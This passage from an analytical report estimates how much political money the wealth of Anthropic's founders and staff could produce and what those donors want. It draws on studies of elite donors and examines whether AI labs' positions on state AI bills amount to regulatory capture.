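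| Anthropic's founders | 80 per cent of a 13 per cent stake in a company worth $900 billion | About $90 billion |
| Donor-advised funds of Anthropic's staff | An earlier estimate of $20 billion to $40 billion, raised because the company's value had grown | About $60 billion |

Ransohoff assumed that the owners would want to spend 10 per cent of the $370 billion total each year, or $37 billion. Ransohoff considers that rate conservative because foundations pay out an average of 5 to 9 per cent of their assets a year and donor-advised funds 20 to 25 per cent. If both companies doubled in value and donors aimed for 15 per cent, the figure would approach $100 billion a year. Americans currently give about $600 billion a year to charity.

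The $37 billion is what donors would like to spend if they could find enough good projects. Nearly 60 per cent of the wealth behind that figure belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, whose shares are still unlisted. If donors spent only 5 per cent of the total wealth each year, the minimum for private foundations, they would spend $18.5 billion a year. But the founders' pledge was worth $22 billion more at Anthropic's offer price than Ransohoff assumed.

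Experienced philanthropists doubt that the money will move so fast. Geneva Global's *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026) compared the excitement about AI wealth with earlier predictions about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and MacKenzie Scott, and concluded that it would change less than people expect. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told Pollard that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects the sense of danger around AI to make these donors feel more urgency than earlier ones did.

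Even a small part of the total would be a lot of money for AI oversight. If donors spent 1 per cent of the $37 billion on AI policy research, training and permitted lobbying, they would spend $370 million a year, almost five times what AI super PACs spent on congressional races in the whole 2026 cycle. That could pay for 37 organisations the size of the Institute for Progress, though finding qualified people to run them might be harder than finding the money.

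### Does more wealth mean more political giving?

People who become much richer do not necessarily give much more to politics. Economists measure this with the wealth elasticity of giving, the percentage by which giving rises when wealth rises by 1 per cent. A donor whose fortune doubles also doubles their political gifts if the elasticity is one, and gives the same amount as before if it is zero.

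The closest evidence on billionaires comes from Bonica and Rosenthal's *Rising Economic Inequality and Campaign Contributions from Very Wealthy Americans*, which tracks the political gifts of people on the Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans from 1982 to 2014. Across the group as a whole, political giving rose in proportion to wealth, an elasticity of about one. But Republican donors responded far more strongly than Democratic donors, who usually did not give more to politics when they became richer.

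An Anthropic founder's stake roughly doubled between the spring funding round and early December 2026. The founder's political gifts would also double if their elasticity were one, and would rise by about 44 per cent if it were a half. If the founder behaved like the typical Democratic donor in Bonica and Rosenthal's study, they would hardly rise at all. The study also found that the Forbes 400 had moved towards the Democrats over the period, partly because technology had created so many of the new fortunes. If that pattern still held, an AI boom would raise political giving by a smaller proportion than it raised wealth.

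There are good reasons not to rely on the pattern. The data stop in 2014, and several of the largest technology donors now support Republicans. AI donors also don't divide neatly by party, since both of the main AI political networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. The study followed people who were already among the richest in the country, whereas most of Anthropic's staff have never had a fortune before. Someone who has just become able to give $1 million may behave differently from a billionaire whose wealth rises by a tenth.

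Broader data confirm that the rich supply most campaign money, but also show that they give far more to some candidates than to others. *Plutopopulism* (Kates, Manning and colleagues, 2025) matched property values to voter files and campaign donations for 108 million Americans across the elections from 2012 to 2020. The wealthiest tenth gave about 55 per cent of the money in Donald Trump's itemised donations in 2020, the lowest proportion for any candidate in the study. In 2016, the wealthy had given Trump far less than they gave other presidential candidates. Rich people choose between candidates for many reasons, and AI policy will be only one of them. The study measures wealth through property, so it would miss the wealth of an engineer who rents a flat in San Francisco and owns $20 million of shares.

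Rich people give surprisingly little to politics, given that government decisions can be worth billions to them. Stephen Ansolabehere, John de Figueiredo and James Snyder argued in 2003 that most donors are not trying to buy anything. According to *Why is there so little money in US politics* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes, they saw donations as consumption, something people do because they enjoy taking part. In their data, contributions rose by about 1 per cent for each 1 per cent rise in income. They also estimated that the average top manager at a large American company gave $7,500 to campaigns and committees in the 1997–98 cycle, when the law allowed $25,000.

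If this theory applies to AI donors, most will give a small and fairly steady fraction of their wealth. But in the same data, close elections attracted more money, which suggests that donors care about results. A person who thinks advanced AI could kill people, or that strict rules could ruin a company, also has a stronger motive to give than someone who merely enjoys politics.

Estimates based only on recorded gifts may also understate what donors contribute. In *Unobserved Contributions and Political Influence* (2024), Battaglini, Leone Sciabolazza and colleagues studied 278 deaths among the top donors to House campaigns between 2008 and 2018. A candidate who lost a top donor became about 2.8 percentage points less likely to win, and the size of the donor's direct gifts did not explain the effect. They concluded that important donors also bring in other donors, contacts and money that is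 hard to trace.

### Do charity and politics compete for the same money?

A donor who gives 80 per cent of a fortune to charity might also give to politics as part of the same mission, or might feel they have already given enough. French tax records provide some of the best evidence on this question. *Do the Rich Substitute Political Giving for Charitable Giving?* (Cagé and Guillot, 2021) uses them to study a 2017 reform that replaced France's general wealth tax with a tax on real estate. Before the reform, households that paid the wealth tax could claim back 75 per cent of a charitable gift, so giving €100 cost them €25. About two-thirds of these households then stopped owing the tax and could claim only the 66 per cent income tax credit, which raised the cost of the same gift to €34. The cost of political gifts did not change.

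Cagé and Guillot compared these households with others that still paid the tax on real estate. They looked at households with similar tax savings from the reform, to separate the effect of the higher cost of charity from that of having more money. They found that a 10 per cent rise in the cost of charity made a household 0.18 percentage points more likely to give to politics, an increase of 4.5 per cent on the average rate. Political donors also gave about 3 per cent more. Charities with political aims lost more donations than other charities, which suggests that some charitable giving had already been political.

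The result suggests that charity and politics compete for donations, at least a little. In the American example above, giving a dollar to charity costs a donor as little as 41 cents, while giving one to a super PAC costs the full dollar, so tax law may be holding AI money back from campaigns. But France caps gifts to parties at €7,500 per person a year, and the average political gift in the study was under €500, so we don't know how a founder with $18 billion would respond. Studies of the United States disagree. Cagé and Guillot cite one that found people gave less to politics when they gave more to charity, and another that found the two rose together.

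### An illustrative estimate

No one can forecast what Anthropic's seven founders will spend on politics, but simple arithmetic shows which assumptions matter. When the shares traded at about $75, each founder's stake was worth $18 billion, for a total of $126 billion. If they keep their pledge to give 80 per cent to charity, about $25 billion of that would remain. Spending 0.1 per cent of the remainder on politics in each two-year election cycle would come to $25 million per cycle, and spending 0.5 per cent would come to $126 million.

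The lower rate is based on past political spending. The 100 billionaire families who gave most to federal elections in 2024 spent $2.6 billion, about 0.1 per cent of their combined wealth, according to Tashman and Rice. Because these were the biggest donors, an ordinary billionaire probably gives a smaller fraction. A few give a much larger one. Timothy Mellon, an heir to a banking and oil fortune, spent $197 million in 2024, or 1.4 per cent of his family's $14 billion.

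| Share price | Seven stakes | Left after the pledge | At 0.1 per cent | At 0.5 per cent | At 1.4 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $37.50 | $63 billion | $12.6 billion | $13 million | $63 million | $176 million |
| $75 | $126 billion | $25.2 billion | $25 million | $126 million | $353 million |
| $83 (offer price) | $140 billion | $28 billion | $28 million | $140 million | $393 million |
| $122 (December 3) | $206 billion | $41 billion | $41 million | $206 million | $577 million |

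The founders' willingness to spend matters much more than the share price. The result roughly triples between the lowest and highest prices in the table, but rises fourteenfold between the lowest and highest spending rates. The pledge also matters, because founders can use the shares for any purpose until they give them away, and 0.1 per cent of the full $126 billion would be $126 million.

At $75 a share, the founders could match the $79 million that AI super PACs spent on congressional races with about 0.3 per cent of their remaining wealth. Matching the more than $278 million that Elon Musk spent on the 2024 elections would take 1.1 per cent. By October 21, 2026, Musk had given over $365 million in the midterm cycle, the most by any individual in a federal cycle since unlimited giving began in 2010, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech titans, crypto moguls dominate US midterm money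 race*. Gioino (2026), in *After topping 2024’s donor list, Elon Musk promised to do 'a lot less'*, later put his total since May 2025 at $427 million.

George Soros and his son Alex, the best-known Democratic donors, gave $103.7 million to super PACs by late August 2026, according to *Here are the 20 biggest donors in the midterm election cycle* (Silverio, 2026), an article from a conservative news service. The seven founders could match that sum by giving about 0.4 per cent of their wealth. This would make them among the largest donors in the country, but their donations would still be a small part of the roughly $9.8 billion that candidates, parties and committees had raised for the 2026 elections by early October, according to CNBC figures in Political Wire's *Midterm Megadonors Favor Republicans* (2026).

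The founders could fund any of these scenarios before the lock-up ends. Their sales in the listing left them about $1.5 billion between them after federal tax, more than the $577 million in the highest case. Publicly recorded gifts have been much smaller so far. Sledge reported in late October that Dario Amodei had given $1 million to Public First's super PAC network. He gave the money before the listing, and it equals about 0.03 per cent of the $3.6 billion that would remain of an $18 billion stake after the pledge.

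Anthropic's other staff could matter more than its founders. Even if the reported total for staff equity includes the founders' shares, everyone else held about $92 billion at the offer price. No public pledge covers all of that money, though many employees have made their own charitable commitments. If staff spent 0.1 per cent of it on politics, they would contribute $92 million, more than three times what the founders would contribute at the same rate. But there are thousands of them, with different opinions, and some would support the other side or ignore AI policy altogether.

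People who might prefer lighter rules could also spend large sums. At its October 2025 value, 0.1 per cent of Jensen Huang's stake in Nvidia would be $175 million. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the co-founders of Andreessen Horowitz, have already given $25 million each to Leading the Future, according to Stan. Each gift equals what all seven Anthropic founders combined would spend in the lowest-rate scenario at $75 a share.

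## What do technology donors want from government?

Donation records show whom rich people support, but rarely why. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2018), Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra surveyed hundreds of technology founders and chief executives in February 2017 about taxes, welfare, trade, social issues and regulation. Most wanted higher taxes on the rich but lighter regulation of business, a combination rare among other wealthy Americans. If the new AI millionaires think the same way, they will give generously to Democrats and be unhelpful to AI oversight. But the surveys did not ask about dangerous AI, and some technology billionaires have since moved towards the Republicans. Many of the AI lab employees who give to politics also support stricter rules.

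### Founders who liked taxes but not regulation

Broockman and colleagues tried to reach 4,245 founders and chief executives listed in Crunchbase, a database of technology companies. They received 691 replies, a response rate of 16 per cent, and excluded 88 from people who were neither citizens nor residents of the United States. Most of the remaining respondents were millionaires, and a typical one ran a company of about 100 people. For comparison, the researchers also surveyed 1,152 people who had donated to one of the parties and 1,636 members of the public.

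The founders were liberal on most subjects. About 75 per cent had backed Hillary Clinton in 2016, and 9 per cent had backed Trump. Most supported higher taxes on incomes over $1 million (83 per cent) and universal health care even if it meant raising taxes (82 per cent). Nearly all supported same-sex marriage, and 56 per cent wanted more immigration. Few were libertarians. Only 24 per cent said they would like to live in a society where the government provided nothing but defence and policing, compared with 68 per cent of Republican donors and 44 per cent of ordinary Democrats.

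On employment, the founders' views resembled those of Republicans. Eighty-two per cent thought it was too hard to fire workers, and 74 per cent wanted labour unions to lose influence, which only 18 per cent of Democratic donors wanted. Seventy per cent did not want the government to regulate Uber as strictly as taxis. On an index from 0 to 1 that combined all the questions on regulation, the founders were within 0.05 points of Republican donors and less favourable to regulation than ordinary Republican voters.

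The researchers also asked people which of four statements came closest to their own view.

| Government should | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires among the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate business tightly and tax the wealthy to fund social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Not regulate tightly, but tax the wealthy | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly, but not tax the wealthy | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
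| Do neither | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

The last column is based on only about 70 people, but the gap between the founders and both groups of donors is too large to be explained by sampling error.

### Principle or self-interest?

Broockman and colleagues argued that founders' values, and not just the cost to their companies, help explain why they might oppose regulation. In their account, each industry attracts people with certain predispositions, which are lasting values that shape their views on many issues. The founders scored low on authoritarianism and racial resentment and high on cosmopolitanism, which the researchers measured partly by asking about foreign travel and whether people had eaten sushi. People with those traits tend to hold liberal views on social issues, welfare and trade. The founders also admired markets and entrepreneurs, and people who do so tend to dislike regulation.

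Researchers tested whether founders would defend a principle when their own industry had nothing to gain. They asked half the respondents whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand was high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on holidays. Among founders, 93 per cent thought Uber's pricing was fair and 96 per cent thought the florists' was. In the general public, most Democrats and most Republicans thought the florists' pricing was unfair.

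In a second experiment, people said how strongly they agreed that government regulation of business "does more harm than good". For some of them, the researchers replaced "business" with the name of an industry. Founders agreed more strongly when asked about the technology industry, by 0.28 points on a four-point scale. The shift was larger among Democratic donors, at 0.46 points, even though most of them had no stake in technology companies, so founders did not seem to be making a special exception for themselves.

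To study people who had not yet started a career, the researchers surveyed students in March 2018 at Stanford, which produces the most founders of American technology companies. Among computer science students, 57 per cent chose light regulation with taxes on the wealthy, almost the same share as among founders and higher than the 39 per cent among biology students. But on unions, the computer science students agreed with other Democrats, so founders may have come to dislike unions only after they became employers.

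These results make pure self-interest an unlikely explanation, though they don't rule it out. Students can anticipate their future interests, and a software founder loses nothing by defending florists. Broockman and colleagues acknowledged that they could not prove what caused the founders' views, and left open what happens when a founder's values conflict with the industry's interests. AI oversight can create that conflict for a lab employee who fears the technology and owns shares in the lab.

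### How much of this applies to AI?

The surveys are weaker evidence about AI rules than the headline finding suggests. The regulation index mixed questions about firing workers, gig work and taxis with questions about drones, self-driving cars and internet companies. The founders' most extreme answers were about labour. A person can want firing staff to be easy and still think the government should test a dangerous machine before anyone sells it.

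Founders were much less hostile to regulation when asked about specific products. Respondents said whether regulation should increase, stay the same or decrease for three technology products (drones, self-driving cars and internet data) and three other industries (finance, health insurance, and oil and gas). On a scale where 0 means increase, 0.5 means no change and 1 means decrease, the published regression puts founders at about 0.35 for the technology products and 0.28 for the other industries, and Democrats at 0.25 and 0.20. Founders wanted less regulation than Democrats did, but their average answer, even for their own industry's products, fell between "increase" and "stay the same".

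Founders' views on regulation also varied by industry. On average, they slightly agreed that regulating business in general did more harm than good, but disagreed when asked about banks or drug companies. Drug companies must show that a product is safe before they sell it. A founder who came to think of frontier AI as more like a drug than a taxi app could support compulsory testing without changing their general view of regulation.

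The survey respondents also differ from today's AI donors. Most were millionaires with small or medium-sized companies, not billionaires, and few could have had a stake in a frontier lab. Founders of small companies may not object to rules that apply only to the largest developers, as the heaviest duties in New York's law do. The researchers did not survey venture investors or ordinary technology employees as separate groups, so the results are weak evidence about either group.

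### The billionaires' move to the right

The surveys also came before some of the richest people in technology changed sides. The Washington Post's *How billionaires took over American politics* (2025) found that, in federal and state donations in 2020, billionaires who had made their money in technology or finance gave about $186 million more to Democrats than to Republicans. In 2024, they gave about $509 million more to Republicans, on top of the $294 million that Elon Musk spent to help elect Trump and other Republicans. The analysis did not separate technology from finance, so the size of the change among technology billionaires alone is unclear.

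The Post attributed the technology billionaires' move to resentment of the Biden administration, which had criticised and policed their industry, and to Republican promises to embrace cryptocurrency and limit AI regulation. That would fit the 2017 surveys, in which founders already disagreed with Democrats about regulation. The disagreement may have mattered more to them once the government began regulating their own companies more aggressively. But donations can't show whether these billionaires also changed their minds about taxes or just decided that taxes mattered less.

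The richest donors as a whole also lean Republican. More than 80 per cent of the money that the 100 wealthiest Americans gave to federal campaigns in 2024 went to Republicans, according to the Post. Fortune (2026) cited a lower figure, 70 per cent, from Americans for Tax Fairness, which counted the 100 billionaire families that gave the most rather than the 100 richest people. In July 2026, billionaires' donations still favoured Republicans overall. Important exceptions include Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn and one of the Democrats' most reliable large donors. Fortune (2024) examined donations by Silicon Valley's best-known figures before the 2024 presidential election and found support for both parties.

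Giving to Republicans is also an imperfect sign of what a donor wants on AI. Republicans include Senator Josh Hawley, who told the Post that the party had not always done enough for working people, and Trump's former adviser Stephen Bannon, who has attacked technology leaders as self-interested. Musk's money helped elect Republicans with many different views on AI. His company's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law is better evidence of what he wants from regulation.

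### Why most executives can move left while the money stays right

A few large gifts can outweigh thousands of small ones. Suppose 99 executives each give $5,000 to Democrats and one gives $5 million to Republicans. Then 99 per cent of the donors support Democrats, but 91 per cent of the money goes to Republicans. A less extreme version of this has happened in American business.

In *The Political Transformation of Corporate America, 2001–2022*, Steel (2025) estimated where 97,469 directors and executives fall on a left-right scale, based on the candidates and groups they donated to. The average executive was moderately conservative in 2001 and close to the centre by 2022, and the share who were conservative fell from about half to 35 per cent. Technology companies were among those that moved considerably to the left.

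Individual executives changed very little, and Steel calculated that about 86 per cent of the shift came from new executives replacing earlier ones. In an article for the website ProMarket, Steel extended the data to 2024 and found that the move to the left had levelled off but not reversed, despite the publicity around converts such as the venture investor Marc Andreessen. However, the average dollar was still to the right of the average donor, and further right than at the start of the century.

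Under Steel's scores, a technology founder who gives to Democrats because of abortion and immigration but wants less regulation would count simply as a liberal. Steel found that companies with more liberal leaders were more likely to speak out for LGBTQ rights, but cautioned that their lobbying on ordinary business matters might be no different. A company with liberal leaders therefore may not support strict AI rules.

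The study also found that chief executives were the most conservative group throughout the period and senior managers the most liberal, with directors and other top executives in between. Steel followed individuals as they changed jobs and found that promotion had almost no effect on how conservative they were. Chief executives mostly held their more conservative views before they got the job. If wealth changes people's politics as little as promotion does, Anthropic's new millionaires will keep most of their old views. That is a big assumption, because few promotions bring a gain as large as $20 million in shares.

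Employees of large technology companies moved towards Republicans much less than the billionaires did. In 2022, Pardes and Burke found in *Big Tech Moves (Slightly) to the Right* that only 15 per cent of donations from staff at Google, Apple, Amazon and Meta had gone to Republicans in that election cycle, though this was more than in the previous two.

### Do employees follow their employers?

If employees tend to support the same politicians as their employer, a lab's leaders could influence far more in political donations than they give personally. Some employers share their political preferences with staff. Koch Industries, for example, has sent employees material about its preferred choices and encouraged them to donate and vote.

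*How the Workplace Affects Employee Political Contributions* (Stuckatz, 2021) compared the donations of employees with those of company PACs at 12,737 listed American companies between 2003 and 2018. It found that 16.7 per cent of employees' donations went to candidates whom their company's PAC also supported. Employees and executives both gave more to a politician when the company's PAC did. The pattern was strongest for powerful, moderate politicians who could be useful to the company, which suggests that employees were partly protecting the business they worked for. When a company PAC suddenly changed how it divided its money between the parties, employees' donations shifted modestly in the same direction.

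Anthropic may soon provide a test of Stuckatz's findings. In April 2026 it created AnthroPAC, a PAC that will pass its employees' donations to candidates from both parties, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). If the findings apply, Anthropic's employees should start to give somewhat more to the Republicans AnthroPAC supports, especially those on powerful committees. If employees give only to candidates who want strict AI rules, the company probably has little influence on their donations.

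### What lab employees do with their own money

Federal donation records already show a split between leaders and staff at one lab. The San Francisco news site Mission Local examined filings from January 2025 to June 2026. Many of the donations in them went to two Democrats running for Congress who had written state AI laws: Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and Scott Wiener, who led the effort to pass California's SB 53.

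| Lab | Gifts from leaders | Gifts from other staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei: $1 million to Public First | $2.2 million to Public First from five people; $790,000 to a pro-Bores committee from one person; $254,000 to Bores; about $200,000 to Wiener |
| OpenAI | Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna: $50 million to Leading the Future and a pro-Trump super PAC; Sam Altman: $7,000 to Senator Mark Warner | $405,000 to pro-Bores committees from three people; $86,000 to Bores; $93,000 to Wiener |
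| Google DeepMind | None reported | At least $320,000, including $250,000 from one engineer to Public First and about $19,000 to Wiener |

Anthropic's chief executive and its largest staff donors supported the same side. OpenAI's largest staff donors paid for advertising in favour of Bores, while a network that Brockman funded spent $6 million against him. Zhao Li, a political scientist at New York University, told Mission Local that these workers are hard to replace, which gives them the security to disagree with their employer in public.

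The split fits Steel's finding that chief executives tend to be more conservative than the managers below them. But Amodei and Brockman both help run a lab, so rank can't explain why they are on opposite sides. Broockman and colleagues' theory that workplaces attract people with particular values explains this better, even though their main finding would have predicted the wrong result. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought it was developing AI too recklessly, and their company has probably attracted people with similar fears. People who join a lab for that reason may support AI rules even if they dislike regulation in general.

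Alex Turner, a safety researcher who resigned from DeepMind in July over its AI contract with the Pentagon, told Mission Local that he gave to Wiener partly because no federal law requires labs to report cybersecurity incidents to the government. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* suggested that some donors are also influenced by effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort will do the most good. Many of its followers consider advanced AI exceptionally dangerous. Transformer's largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which also funds AI safety work.

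However, only a small and unusual part of the workforce has given anything. Transformer reported that Anthropic employees had given more than $880,000 directly to campaigns by the end of March 2026, an average of over $12,500 per donor. That implies about 70 donors, at a company that had roughly 5,300 employees by November. OpenAI's staff had given about $300,000, and many of the largest donors there seemed to work on safety. Donation records may miss employees who think the rules are already too strict or who never think about them.

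Even among donors, a few people provide most of the money. Transformer's *Anthropic*, a running tally of federal filings, lists $5.29 million from the company's employees to AI-related groups and candidates. Gifts from Amodei and six colleagues to Public First and to Dream NYC, a committee that supported Bores, make up about three-quarters of that. The total shows that several very committed people at Anthropic want stricter rules, but not what a typical employee thinks.

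Donations from Google staff are smaller and slightly more mixed. Transformer counted $274,451, mostly to Wiener, Bores and other Democrats, with about 7 per cent going to Republicans, chiefly Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. The tally excludes the DeepMind engineer's $250,000 gift to Public First.

### Did 99.8 per cent of Anthropic's donations go to Democrats?

Critics of Anthropic have claimed its people support only one party. Buzzetti wrote in *Bull Moose Project Releases New Report on the Pervasive Influence* that 99.8 per cent of political donations by Anthropic's founders, board and employees had gone to Democrats. Buzzetti is president of the Bull Moose Project, a conservative group that wants Congress to override state AI laws.

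Bull Moose Project's summary of the report, *The $43 Billion Machine*, applies the same figure of 99.8 per cent to a much larger pool of money, $611 million from wealthy supporters of effective altruism as well as Anthropic's founders, board, investors and employees. Dustin Moskovitz alone gave $135 million of that. The $5.29 million that Anthropic's staff have given to AI-related causes in this election cycle would be less than 1 per cent of such a total, so the percentage would hardly change if all of them had given to Republicans. An earlier version of the accusation, Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats*, was about the company's supporters rather than its workforce.

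The federal records do not support such an exact figure for employees. Anthropic's staff gave $105,000 to Defending Our Values PAC, Public First's Republican arm. That is only 2 per cent of the total in Transformer's tally, but ten times what the claim allows. The Bull Moose Project may have calculated its figure before those gifts. Most of the remaining money went to Public First itself, which supports candidates from both parties, so it cannot be assigned clearly to either one.

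The claim is right about the general direction. All seven candidates in the tally are Democrats, and they received about $780,000 from Anthropic's staff. But the tally covers only politicians and groups with a connection to AI policy, so it misses any gifts that employees made for other reasons. Party preference also can't explain why donors chose Bores, who was running against other Democrats in a primary.

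### What each group probably wants

The table gives the most likely position of each group, with the confidence that the evidence justifies in brackets.

| Group | Higher taxes on the rich | Labour rules | State AI laws | Compulsory safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Startup founders | In favour (medium) | Want lighter rules (high) | Against (medium) | May accept it for the largest labs (low) |
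| Technology billionaires and heads of labs | Divided (low) | Want lighter rules (medium) | Mostly against, with exceptions such as Amodei (medium) | Divided (low) |
| Venture investors | Divided (low) | Want lighter rules (medium) | Mostly against (medium) | Against broad requirements (low) |
| Lab employees who donate | In favour (low) | Unclear | In favour (high) | In favour (medium) |
| Lab employees who do not donate | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

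The prediction about founders and labour rules is the safest because the researchers asked about those rules directly, in several ways, and got lopsided answers. The prediction about taxes is less certain. The same survey found strong support for higher taxes, but it is nearly ten years old, and founders who have since moved towards the Republicans, as the billionaires did, may have changed their minds.

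Founders' views on state AI laws are partly a guess based on their general dislike of regulation. The evidence on investors comes from donations by the most active ones, such as Andreessen and Ben Horowitz's gifts to Leading the Future. Investors who give nothing to AI groups may think differently. Leading the Future has also supported a weakened version of New York's law, so opposing strict state laws doesn't always mean opposing any law.

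Lab employees who donate clearly support the legislators who wrote state AI laws. Their views on testing are harder to judge, because those laws rely mainly on disclosure, and a gift to Bores or Wiener doesn't show whether the donor would also let the government block a model. The only evidence of their views on taxes is that they favour Democrats. The Stanford students' answers suggest that young programmers may not share their bosses' views on unions.

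The last group in the table could change these predictions the most. Nearly all the donations in the records came from people who had cash before Anthropic's listing. Thousands of their colleagues will be able to sell most of their shares during 2027, and their first political donations will show whether the early donors were typical.

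## Can people who own AI shares be trusted to back strict AI rules?

A donor who owns shares in a frontier lab has money at stake in the rules they pay to promote. A rule that slows frontier AI lowers the shares' value, while a rule that mainly burdens the lab's rivals could raise it. So far, Anthropic and its shareholders have given real support to disclosure rules, which cost a large lab little. Their support has been weaker for giving government the power to stop a model's release, the rule that could cost them most.

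### What a rule does to a shareholder

Suppose a donor owns $20 million of shares in a lab worth $1 trillion, with annual revenue of $50 billion. Congress is considering two rules. The first would make every frontier lab wait six months for an outside test before releasing a model. If investors expect the delay to cut the lab's future profits by a tenth, the shares fall by a tenth and the donor loses $2 million.

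The second rule would make every developer, whatever its size, spend $50 million a year on audits. That is a thousandth of the lab's revenue but a quarter of a smaller competitor's $200 million revenue. If so many small competitors and free models disappear that the lab can raise its prices by 5 per cent without losing customers, it earns an extra $2.5 billion a year and pays $50 million for audits. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of annual profit, the lab's value rises by $49 billion, and the donor gains $980,000.

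Nearly all of that gain comes from the higher prices. If one small competitor closed, all its customers moved to the lab, and the lab kept 40 per cent of the new revenue as profit, the donor would gain only about $12,000. A shareholder in a giant lab therefore gains very little from driving out startups, but could gain a lot from removing the cheap alternatives that hold down the lab's prices.

Planning to give the money away does not remove the conflict of interest. Under the first rule, the donor's charities would get $18 million instead of $20 million. Donors who believe their gifts will make AI safer therefore have an unselfish reason to protect the share price, which may make their bias harder to notice. But a donor who thinks AI could kill them and their family may gladly give up $2 million to make that less likely.

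### Why a company might ask for regulation

George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture. An industry has a lot to gain from a favourable rule, while each voter loses too little to bother fighting it. Stigler argued that industries therefore often obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that they want, among other things, control over who may enter the market. On this theory, the leading labs would want licences that are hard for newcomers to get.

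Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises competitors' costs by more and prices then rise by more than the company's costs do. The audit rule in the example works this way. The theory predicts that a lab will favour rules it already follows or can follow cheaply.

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, argued that people with moral and financial motives can end up supporting the same law. Baptists supported laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they could sell illegal alcohol while the shops were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for laws that also made the bootleggers money.

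The commercial side of such a coalition often cares most about the details. In 1977, Congress changed the clean air law, which led regulators to require pollution-removing equipment on new coal power stations, even those burning cleaner coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and producers of dirtier eastern coal wanted it achieved this way because power stations would have less reason to switch to cleaner western coal.

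In Yandle's story, the Baptists and the bootleggers are different people, but an AI researcher who fears the technology and owns shares in a lab can be both, and may not know which motive is stronger. A rule can be good for the public even if some supporters profit from it, so the best test is to compare the rules companies support with what those rules would cost them.

### What the companies did

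SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, would have required developers of the largest AI models to guard against catastrophes and allowed the state to sue those that did not. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The table compares the companies' positions on the bill with their positions on later proposals.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Federal pre-emption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Asked for weaker enforcement, then gave cautious support | Endorsed it before it passed | A co-founder criticised an early version; the company backed the final law | Opposed a ban on state laws without a federal replacement; wants a strong national standard |
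| OpenAI | Opposed it | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead | Welcomed the final law | In favour |
| Google | Opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | Its trade groups opposed it | In favour |
| Meta | Opposed it | Lobbied against it, then called the final law a positive step | Belonged to an industry alliance that opposed it | In favour |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Opposed it | Criticised it | Opposed it, but funds a network that supported the final law | In favour |

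Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, which suggests that they expected its duties to hurt them more than any protection from newcomers would help them. Elon Musk supported the bill. He had warned about AI for a decade, but xAI was also trying to catch up with the leading companies at the time, so a law that slowed them might have helped it.

Anthropic's role in SB 1047 can be read in two ways. In July 2024, it asked legislators to drop a proposed new agency and to limit the state's power to act before a catastrophe happened. Legislators accepted some of these requests, and Anthropic then told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

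Dario Amodei gave his own account in a post in December 2026, after Charlie Bullock of LawAI wrote that it was time to judge Anthropic by its actions. The Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 reported in *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026) that Amodei had expected a veto unless at least one large lab was neutral. He drafted alternative structures for the bill, wrote most of the letter requesting amendments, and called the governor. Anthropic weakened the bill but may also have given it its best chance of becoming law.

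SB 53 required less of the labs. It exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million from its main duties, and Amodei (2025) wrote in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* that Anthropic had proposed an early version of that exemption. Anthropic's revenue was then running at an annual rate of $7 billion, so the law covered Anthropic and exempted its smallest competitors, the reverse of what Stigler's theory predicts. But Anthropic already published a safety framework, so the law required little new from Anthropic while making other large labs do something similar. This fits both a mild version of raising rivals' costs and a sincere belief that every lab should publish a framework.

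Company support for the RAISE Act came after the law had been weakened. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, complained in June 2025 that the bill was too broad and that its fines could endanger smaller companies. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei's June 2026 essay, lists the act among the laws Anthropic helped to pass. This is compatible with Clark's criticism because the governor had cut the penalties in between.

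Anthropic broke most clearly with the rest of the industry over pre-emption. In 2025 other large technology companies lobbied for a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic opposed the ban because it offered no federal rules in exchange, though the company still preferred one national standard to differing state laws. Across all four disputes Anthropic was more willing to accept regulation than the other companies in the table, but it asked for softer terms on the two strictest state bills.

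### David Sacks's accusation

The best-known accusation of capture came from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's AI adviser. In October 2025, he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and blamed it for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Amodei answered that harming startups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

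Some of the people in this argument have investments to protect. Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic as "one of the good guys" and said that his venture firm, Greylock, had invested in it (Fortune, 2025). Sacks made his career in venture capital, an industry that profits when startups do well.

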